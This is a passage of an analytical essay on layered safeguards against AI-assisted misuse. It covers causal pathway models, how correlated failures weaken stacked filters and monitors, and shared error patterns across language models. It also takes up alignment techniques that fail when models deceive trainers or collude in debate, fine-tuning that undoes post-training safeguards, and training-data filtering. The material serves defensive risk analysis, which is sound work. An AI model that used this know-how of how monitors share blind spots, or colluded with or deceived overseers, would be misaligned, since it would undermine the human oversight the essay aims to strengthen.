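risk = 0.01 + 0.99 × P(M) × P(U) × [P(H) + P(O) − P(H) × P(O)]

The formula multiplies P(M) by P(U), so the benefit of lowering one shrinks in proportion as the other falls. But the benefit of lowering P(H) is proportional to 1 − P(O), so it grows as P(O) falls. Removing H lowers the risk by 0.0297 when P(O) is 0.4, and by 0.0495 once O has been removed.

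Substitutes can still be worth using together if neither works perfectly. A safeguard that halves P(M) lowers the risk by about 0.035. Adding another that halves P(U) lowers it by a further 0.017, about half as much.

The rule about shared and parallel pathways has exceptions, though none occurs in the example. Suppose the pathways were {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D}. Someone who already has C and D can cause the harm with either A or B, so removing only one doesn't prevent it. Someone with neither C nor D needs both A and B, so removing either is enough. Whether safeguards on A and B are complements or substitutes across the whole population therefore depends on how common C and D are.

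### Why a safeguard can look weak on its own

If the share of the risk "due to" a condition is the reduction from removing it, the six shares add up to about 260%. M and U push the total up, as smoking and drinking did in the cancer figures. H and O pull it down, because their shares add up to only 62%, although removing both eliminates 87% of the risk. The 25-point difference comes from cases in which the person had help from both kinds of model, so removing only one would have changed nothing.

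If a defender can't remove E, every blocking set includes L, even though L looks like the least useful safeguard in the table. Once M is gone, removing L eliminates all the remaining risk. Someone who tested the safeguards one at a time and kept the best performers would discard L and keep M and U, which duplicate each other.

The measured share can also change while the safeguard stays the same. If open-weight help spread until O held for 95% of people, removing H alone would cut the risk by only about 2%. If the defender then found a way to remove O, removing H as well would cut the remaining risk by 83%. *The causal pie model* makes the same point with an imaginary planet where everyone has the genes for phenylketonuria but diets vary. Diet would explain all the variation in the disease there, whereas genes explain it on Earth, even though the biology is the same.

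So a figure such as "this filter prevents 2% of the risk" depends on the other safeguards and enabling conditions in place, as well as on the filter itself. A planner can use it to decide what to add today if nothing else is going to change, but not to decide which safeguards to combine.

### Redundant causation

Epidemiologists have studied the same difficulty as redundant causation, in which a person completes two or more pathways to the same disease. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that it can make a true cause look weak, or even harmless, in a study with no other flaws.

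They imagine 100 people with a certain gene deletion and 100 otherwise identical people without it. After twelve years, five people in the first group and three in the second have liver cancer, a ratio of 1.7. The deletion contributed to three of the five cases in the first group. One of those three people later acquired all the components of a separate pathway, and so would have developed cancer without the deletion, but later. Comparing all five cases with the two in which the deletion played no part gives a ratio of 2.5. If one more of the three had also completed a separate pathway, the study would have shown a ratio of 1.25. If all three had, it would have shown no effect.

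Gatto and Campbell follow earlier work in separating etiologic cases, where the exposure helped cause the disease when it occurred, from excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. In the misuse example, a hosted model is part of a complete pathway in 63% of harmful cases, but only 37% of all harmful cases would not have happened without it. An investigator who counts how often attackers had hosted help will therefore get a larger number than a defender who counts how many attacks its removal would have prevented, and both can be right.

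A person is much more likely to complete two pathways when the pathways share conditions. The chance of completing {H, M, U} is 0.05, and the chance of completing {O, M, U} is 0.04. If these pathways shared no conditions, a person would complete both with probability 0.002. Because they share M and U, anyone who completes one needs only one more condition to complete the other, and the probability of completing both is 0.02, ten times as high.

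Gatto and Campbell regard the smaller, excess figure as an underestimate because they want to find every cause of a disease. A defender deciding on one safeguard now should use the excess figure, since that is the harm the safeguard would prevent. But a small excess effect is weak evidence that a condition is unimportant, because it may only mean that attackers currently have an alternative.

### Testing whether two conditions share a pathway

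So far the pathways have been known. Epidemiologists usually have to work the other way, from rates of disease to the pathways behind them. Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins developed a test for whether two conditions ever act together in one pathway. It uses the risk among people with both conditions (p11), with only one of them (p10 and p01) and with neither (p00). If

p11 − p10 − p01 > 0

then at least one pathway requires both conditions.

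To see why, suppose we knew what would happen to each person under every combination of conditions, and scored harm as 1 and no harm as 0. The contrast can be positive on average only if it is positive for at least one person. That person must be harmed when both conditions are present but not when only one is. The pathway that causes the harm must therefore need both conditions, because a pathway that didn't need one of them would still be complete without it.

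This version is strict. A person who would come to harm whatever happened contributes 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which can hide a real interaction. If neither condition ever prevents the harm, we can add the last risk back and use an easier test:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 > 0

People who would come to harm regardless now contribute zero. However, the easier test can give a wrong result if the assumption fails. Suppose the only two pathways to harm are the presence of the second condition and the absence of the first. Anyone then comes to harm in every combination except having the first condition alone, so the test gives 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. This wrongly indicates a pathway that needs both conditions.

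In the misuse example, the risk is 0.703 for people with both M and U and 0.01 for everyone else, so the easier test gives +0.693. For H and O, the risk is 0.109 with either or both and 0.01 with neither, so the test gives −0.099. These results are correct because M and U share pathways and H and O don't. The contrast also measures how safeguards interact, because it equals the benefit of removing the first condition while the second is still present, minus the benefit of removing it once the second is gone. A positive value means the safeguards are substitutes, and a negative value means they are complements.

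A zero or negative contrast doesn't rule out that two conditions share a pathway. H and M share {H, M, U}, and their contrast is +0.297. If everyone had help from an open-weight model, that contrast would fall to zero, but {H, M, U} would still be a pathway. A positive contrast shows that two conditions share a pathway, but not what else that pathway contains or whether they share others.

With two conditions there are nine classes of pathway, because each condition must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, explains that four observed risks can't determine nine unknowns, so data can reveal an interaction but can only set limits on its size. Lee derives these limits by assuming that no person completes two classes of pathway at the same instant. For M and U, his formulas put the probability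 of having everything else that a shared pathway needs between 0.697 and 0.703. The true figure in the example is 0.7, the chance that some model helps.

Lee's method gave a less clear result when he applied it to real data, from a study of high blood pressure in 4,897 people. The risk was 27.2% among people who were both overweight and at least 40 years old, 14.7% among those who were only older, 11.1% among those who were only overweight, and 4.4% among the rest. The strict contrast is about 1.5 percentage points. By Lee's calculation, pathways that need both age and excess weight could account for as little as 15% of the risk in the first group, and the statistical uncertainty extends down to zero.

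These methods also assume that the groups are otherwise comparable. Attackers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in skill, money or patience, and the gravest harms happen too rarely to give reliable estimates of the four risks. Experiments with harmless stand-in tasks avoid both problems, but the tasks differ somewhat from real misuse.

### Conditions whose absence enables harm

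Some pathways are open only when a condition is absent, so removing that condition opens them. *Sufficient component cause simulations* (Kezios and Hayes-Larson, 2023) sorts people into four types by how they respond to an exposure. "Doomed" people get the disease either way, "immune" people never do, "causal" types get it only if exposed, and "preventive" types get it only if not exposed. Removing the exposure helps the causal types and harms the preventive ones, so a study that reports only the average effect may hide both effects.

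The misuse example could contain such a pathway if hosted models leave records. Suppose that in 30% of cases (W), only the provider of the hosted model would notice what was going on. As before, nobody would notice in 50% of cases (U), and in the remaining 20% other people would notice anyway. Suppose also that anyone who can get help from a hosted model uses it, and that the provider then stops anyone in the W group. Someone with O, M and W now succeeds only if the hosted model is unavailable, so {O, M, W, not-H} is a fourth pathway.

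With this pathway included, the risk is 0.091. Removing H lowers it to 0.073, a cut of about 20% instead of the original 37%, because some people who would have given themselves away now work unobserved. If P(O) were 0.7 instead of 0.4, removing H would raise the risk from 0.115 to 0.121. With these numbers, removing H raises the risk whenever P(O) is above 0.625.

Rewording the conditions doesn't fix this. Writing "the activity goes unnoticed" in place of "not noticed" works when a condition always favours the harm or always hinders it, but H helps complete one pathway and breaks another. The method of finding blocking sets also needs care here, because it assumes that removing a condition can never complete a pathway. {M, L} still blocks every pathway in this example, since the new one also needs M. In general, the analyst should list the pathways again for each condition they consider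 removing.

The easier test assumes that a condition never prevents harm. Kezios and Hayes-Larson describe a strong form of this assumption, in which no preventive pathway exists, and a weaker form, in which one exists but nobody in the population depends on it. The weaker form may hold today and fail later. For example, the pathway {O, M, W, not-H} would hardly matter if hardly anyone had O, but it would begin to matter as open-weight models improved, even if the hosted model and its safeguards stayed the same.

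### A laboratory trial with novices

An experiment from 2025 may show what happens when people get one condition while others are missing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, and they had goals but no instructions.

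The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference that small. The result surprised people who had seen how well models did on written tests. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

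One explanation is that the work also takes manual and visual skills that come with practice, which a model can't supply through text. People who lack those skills then fail with or without good advice. *The causal pie model* describes a parallel in evolution, where an organism changes only after several mutations accumulate. Only the last mutation seems to have an effect, although all of them are equally necessary. If this explanation is right, the lack of skill is already blocking the pathway, and a safeguard on the model adds little for now. The safeguard would matter more if novices could get the skill some other way.

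Some of the trial's details fit this account. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, as one would expect if advice removed the early obstacles but left the later ones. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone else do the work by hand, as their most helpful resource.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A large effect on computer tasks and almost none in laboratory work is what we would expect if novices lacked a physical skill. The comparison is loose, however. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did most of the written and multiple-choice sets. Models working alone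 often scored higher than the novices who used them, so part of the improvement may have come from copying the models' answers.

### Other explanations for the trial's result

The trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is still evidence against a very large effect on tasks of this kind.

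Redundancy could also explain part of the result, since both groups had the internet. A model adds little if search engines and videos already supply the same knowledge. This is plausible for the cell-growing task, which 55% of people completed without models and 69% with them. It is a poor explanation for the core sequence, because if the internet had supplied everything necessary, far more than 7% of the internet-only group should have finished.

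A third possibility is that participants didn't get the best out of the models. In reflections published by the research organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers points out that such a trial measures both a model's ability and its users' skill with it, so it may understate what a determined person could achieve. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work. However, participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, the only task where enough people succeeded for Hong and colleagues to check.

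The strongest objection to the missing-skill account is that the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for one task. Sixty people with models had requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong parts, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had used the right parts with a suitable method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

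That 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at manual work, and nobody knows how the others would have done with the right parts. Still, choosing parts needed no manual skill, and about half of those who tried got either the parts or the method wrong. In the example, H means that a hosted model *helps*. The trial supplied access to models, which is a different condition, and for many participants access did not lead to help. I think this explains the failures on that task better than a lack of manual skill does, though 17 people had a workable plan and still failed.

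If the obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill, a better chatbot will change little, but if it is bad advice, better models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. No later laboratory trial seems to have tested whether newer models help more, and Rodriguez and colleagues still describe greater uplift as something future studies could find.

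Even a large uplift in a new trial would not imply an equally large increase in the risk of harm. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, so they did not measure whether a novice could have obtained them or escaped notice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Similarly, in the misuse example, if the probability that some model helps rises fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.7, the risk rises only 3.3-fold, because {E, L} does not require a model.

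People with some training may be more worrying than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university-level biology could gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that prior experience changed how models affected participants' performance in growing cells, but nearly all the participants were near the bottom of the experience scale, so the study was unlikely to detect a difference.

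A trial could test this directly by randomly giving some participants a model, some hands-on training, some both and some neither. Researchers would then observe all four of the risks that VanderWeele and Robins's test requires, whereas a trial that varies only access to models observes two. A positive contrast would show that the model's advice and the training work together in at least one route to success. The researcher writing for METR warns that trials with experts will be considerably harder to run than the earlier trial, which took a team of four more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million.

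## Safeguards that miss, and safeguards that fail together

Few safeguards remove a condition completely. A supplier who checks buyers turns away most unauthorised ones, and a filter on a hosted model catches many harmful requests. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts it fails to stop. If a safeguard on M misses one attempt in ten, the pathway {H, M, U} stays open for that tenth, but a second safeguard on the same pathway can still stop some of those attempts.

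Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards. They compare it to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes but together reduce the risk substantially.

The usual picture of layered safeguards is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes each protection as a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* draws training, deployment and monitoring as three slices and adds a fourth, society's ability to resist harm or recover from it.

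Real attempts, unlike those in the picture, don't always have to pass through every slice. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home isn't subject to a provider's filters or monitoring, and the expert in {E, L} faces no AI safeguard at all. Each pathway therefore needs its own stack of slices. The picture also doesn't show whether the holes in one slice are related to the holes in the next, which can change the result a hundredfold.

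### How miss rates combine

Suppose three safeguards cover the same pathway and each misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss, then by the product rule 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attempts, or 0.1%, get past all three.

If we don't know how the safeguards depend on each other, we can only say that the joint miss rate is no higher than the lowest individual rate, which is 10% here, because an attempt that gets past all three must get past the best one. The joint rate reaches 10% if all three miss the same attempts.

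Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, proves both results and adds a case between them. A common-cause failure is one event or shared weakness that makes several safeguards fail together. For example, three filters might all rely on the same underlying model, which then handles some kind of text badly. Let γ be the probability of the shared failure, and assume the worst, that every safeguard misses when it strikes. If the safeguards fail independently the rest of the time, then

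joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the miss rates)

With γ at 2%, this gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%. (The 10% miss rates here apply when there is no shared failure. If they are overall rates that already include it, the answer is still about 2.1%.)

| What we assume about three layers that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.1% |
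| A shared failure strikes 2% of the time | up to about 2.1% |
| Nothing | up to 10% |

Adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers the middle figure only from 2.10% to 2.01%. Even a hundred more could not bring it below 2%, because the same shared failure would defeat them all. A defender who needs a joint miss rate of 0.5% can't show that these layers achieve it unless γ is below 0.5%, however much the individual layers improve. If γ fell to 0.4%, the original three layers would just meet the target, at 0.4996%.

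Strictly, γ limits what the defender can prove. The true rate may be lower, because a layer might keep working through the shared failure.

For two layers there is an exact formula. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

joint miss rate = ε₁ε₂ + ρ × √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) × ε₂(1 − ε₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attempts and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the share of attempts that both miss is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. The second layer misses 10% of all attempts but 37% of those that got past the first.

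Even a small correlation between layers can greatly raise the chance that they all miss. The shared failure in the table would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 between two layers with overall miss rates of 10%, yet it makes a joint miss by all three layers about twenty times as likely as it would be under the product rule. The correlations between pairs also don't determine the joint miss rate for three layers. If each misses 10% and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.7%.

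The formula also applies to the enabling conditions. The earlier calculation treated M and U as independent, with a 10% chance that both hold. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because places with lax control of materials also have inattentive staff. The chance that both hold then rises to 16%, and the total risk rises from 7.9% to 12.1%. Correlation between parallel pathways lowers the risk instead. With a correlation of 0.3 between H and O, the chance that at least one model helps falls from 70% to 63%, because people who lack one kind of help are more likely to lack the other too.

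### Programs written independently

Engineers learned to rely on redundancy from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that parts that fail through physical wear can be treated as failing independently, so spare parts greatly increase reliability, but it's not obvious that the same holds for software. Programs don't wear out, but they can have design faults that are there from the start and show up whenever the right input arrives. Filters and refusal training have design faults too.

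N-version programming was an attempt to give software the benefits that spare parts give hardware. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones.

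The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, though only for "the particular problem that was programmed". Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

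Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs were written with different tools.

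Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues took every possible trio of programs and let the majority decide, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times. But voting did little about the shared mistake. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, so the worst trios probably consist of programs that made the same error. That error plays the part of γ. (A majority vote fails when two programs out of three are wrong, whereas a stack of safeguards fails only when all of them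 miss, so layering is more forgiving than voting.)

Programs written independently can fail together even if they share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder for everyone. The same is true of safeguards. Suppose each of three layers misses 5% of ordinary attempts and 55% of skilled ones, one attempt in ten is skilled, and the layers' misses are otherwise independent. Each layer then misses 10% of all attempts. About 0.01% of ordinary attempts and 17% of skilled ones get past all three layers, or 1.7% of all attempts. Multiplying the three overall miss rates would have given 0.1%.

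### Shared errors in language models

Many AI safeguards are language models, such as a filter that reads a user's request or a monitor that checks what another model wrote. If different models make the same errors, stacking them adds less protection than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming problems, using five programming languages and three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. By their measure, the remaining programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, which is 43% and 44% of the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the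 figure was only about a quarter. Changing the style of instruction made hardly any difference.

The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 72% on edge cases. People who want to get past a safeguard look for unusual inputs, so an estimate of the dependence between safeguards based on ordinary requests may be too low. None of the twelve models was a leading one by 2026, but the programs that Ron and colleagues tested came from much newer models and also failed together.

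Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, with one set of 71 answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another of 349 answering 12,032. When two models in the first set both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for company and, in the larger set, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement.

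These percentages don't translate directly into joint miss rates. A filter either blocks a request or lets it through, so two filters that are both wrong about a request always agree. The relevant measure is how often that happens. Some wrong answers on a test are also more tempting than others, and human candidates would probably converge on some of them too.

Kim and colleagues' findings about models as judges are closer to how safeguards work. When one model marked other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A monitor could overlook a harmful output from a similar model for the same reason.

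The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would have perfectly correlated errors, so these correlations don't measure a shared flaw.

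Multiple-choice results also call for caution. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest shared pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that it came mainly from one small model. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern remained. The programming studies are stronger evidence because a preference for certain letters can't affect whether a program passes. But they measure bugs, so how often two filters miss the same harmful request needs to be tested separately.

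### Shared failure modes in alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask how much the failures of real AI safety techniques overlap. They begin by comparing one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique.

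They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. The correlation formula supports this conclusion. If one layer misses 10% of attempts, adding a second that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 3.8%, while adding an independent layer that misses 20% leaves 2%.

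Their subject is alignment, the effort to make AI systems themselves behave safely. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. By their account, all three could fail if

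- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly,
- models learn to deceive their trainers early on,
- training on one narrow bad habit spreads to other behaviour,
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or
- models behave differently in situations unlike their training.

Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. This may expose a deceptive system, but it fails if the two collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is the last one on the list above.

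Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory, as they say themselves. The ticks and crosses in their table are judgements, and they don't always match the text. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for one method, in which humans break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, but Dung and Mai warn of both in the text. The analysis identifies shared failure modes but doesn't measure how often techniques fail together, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition can still fail on different occasions.

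Only part of Dung and Mai's analysis carries over to misuse. Deception by the model and collusion between models matter less when the danger is a human user. Poor generalisation matters just as much, because a model that has learned to refuse familiar harmful requests may comply with an unfamiliar one, and a filter trained on the same examples may let it through. Most safeguards against misuse fall outside the seven techniques Dung and Mai compare, since they deliberately leave out monitoring and governance. They call these omitted measures promising because they work so differently from the seven.

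### When more guards mean less security

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security. An extra guard could be the attackers' accomplice, which Sagan discusses as a common-mode error. Guards may also become less careful because they expect a colleague to notice what they miss (social shirking), and managers who feel well protected may take more risks (overcompensation).

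If the other layers stay the same, an extra layer can never raise the joint miss rate, because at worst it misses everything and changes nothing. It can make matters worse only by weakening the other layers or opening a new pathway, such as a guard who is an accomplice. Suppose each guard independently misses 10% of intruders and has a 0.1% chance of being an accomplice, and one accomplice is enough for an attack to succeed. The chance of success is 10.1% with one guard, 1.2% with two and 0.40% with three, but it rises to 0.41% with four and 1.0% with ten.

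In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system. Common-mode error made extra guards counterproductive. Social shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, the results show that two of the mechanisms could work as Sagan described, but not how often they do.

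*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) endorses Sagan's reasons and goes further, claiming that many attempts to improve security, including attempts by experts, weaken it. Sagan himself acknowledges that his argument is a reason to think carefully about how many guards to hire, but doesn't show that hiring more would bring no substantial benefit. In the invented example, going from one guard to three makes a successful attack about 25 times less likely, and adding guards causes trouble only after that.

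Contractors who maintain a filter or read flagged conversations could leak what it detects. Sagan's other mechanisms may have counterparts too. A supplier might relax its checks because it believes AI companies already screen their users, or a developer might release a more capable model because it trusts its filters. Before adding a layer, a defender should therefore ask who else will gain access and who will become less careful as a result.

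### Making layers more independent

The best new layer is one that keeps working when the others fail. In the example with a 2% shared failure, a fourth layer with the same weakness lowered the bound from 2.10% to 2.01%. A fourth layer that also misses 10% of attempts, but independently of the others, would lower it from 2.10% to 0.21%.

Eslamimehr recommends using different vendors, training data and kinds of input, and not relying on the same written policies. The experiments suggest that some of these differences matter more than others. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, mixing models captured 0.44 of the possible gain, against about 0.25 for a single model, while mixing programming languages or instructions added little. Buying from different companies helps less if their most accurate models make similar errors. Separate teams can also make the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced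 many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and two filters built from the same policy document could inherit its gaps in the same way.

Physical safeguards differ more from a model than its filter does. A supplier deciding whether to ship a restricted material never sees the user's conversation with the model, so wording that gets past both the model and its filter doesn't affect the supplier's decision. But physical and AI safeguards can still share a weakness. An AI company that gives approved researchers wider access and a supplier that sells only to approved laboratories may both rely on the same credentials. Someone with false credentials, or a genuine researcher with bad intentions, could get past both.

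To find such overlaps, testers can run every attempt against every layer, even after one layer has stopped it, and record each result. Multiplying miss rates measured separately for each layer assumes that the layers fail independently. A team can avoid this assumption by measuring how often the second layer misses attempts that got past the first, then multiplying that rate by the first layer's miss rate. In the two-layer example, the combined miss rate is 10% × 37% = 3.7%.

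Testing can't confirm very low joint miss rates, though. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 representative attempts with no joint misses. For Dung and Mai's rate of one in ten billion, it would need about 30 billion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about safety-critical software at NASA. They argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such high reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to replace experimental evidence.

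## Safeguards on AI models and the services that run them

A developer can act against misuse at many points, from choosing the training data to closing a user's account. In the six-condition example, most of these measures reduce the chance that a hosted model helps (H). Monitoring also reduces the chance that the activity goes unnoticed (U), and a few measures affect whether an open-weight model helps (O).

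### Capability thresholds

Developers define thresholds of dangerous capability in advance, test each new model against them, and add some safeguards only when a model has crossed a threshold or might have.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model belongs at that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously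 unknown flaws.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 models and judges that none reaches CB-2. These judgements appear on its Transparency Hub, which summarises the longer "system cards" it publishes with each model.

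A developer can treat a model as CB-1, meaning give it the protections a CB-1 model would need, without proof that a novice would succeed with its help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that such proof would be hard to get. A threshold describes only what a model could contribute without safeguards.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to remove documents about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, some on a full set of documents and some on a filtered one. They filtered out documents on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

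Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, and more than 91% of documents contain too few of them to need further checking. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

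The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer to a question separately, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge or reasoning. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of knowledge. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

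The more important result concerns O. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred training steps (small updates of the model's parameters) or fewer. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, a rival technique that scrambles a trained model's processing of a forbidden subject, but had no such effect on the filtered models. This is probably because techniques applied after training suppress knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model has none to recover.

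O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be the scarcer resource. The benchmark they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering makes an attacker pay for data and expert labour, but a well-funded group could still afford both.

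Filtering also fails if the model can get the missing information another way. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a relevant abstract with each question. A model that can search the web might therefore find the missing information, although a person who could find the same page would need the model less. Circuit breaking made models worse at using supplied text, so each technique partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. No combination of techniques stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

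Filtering training data works well for removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. It works less well against general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to misuse. Filtering would probably do little against fraud or cyberattacks, because these rely on ordinary writing and programming skills.

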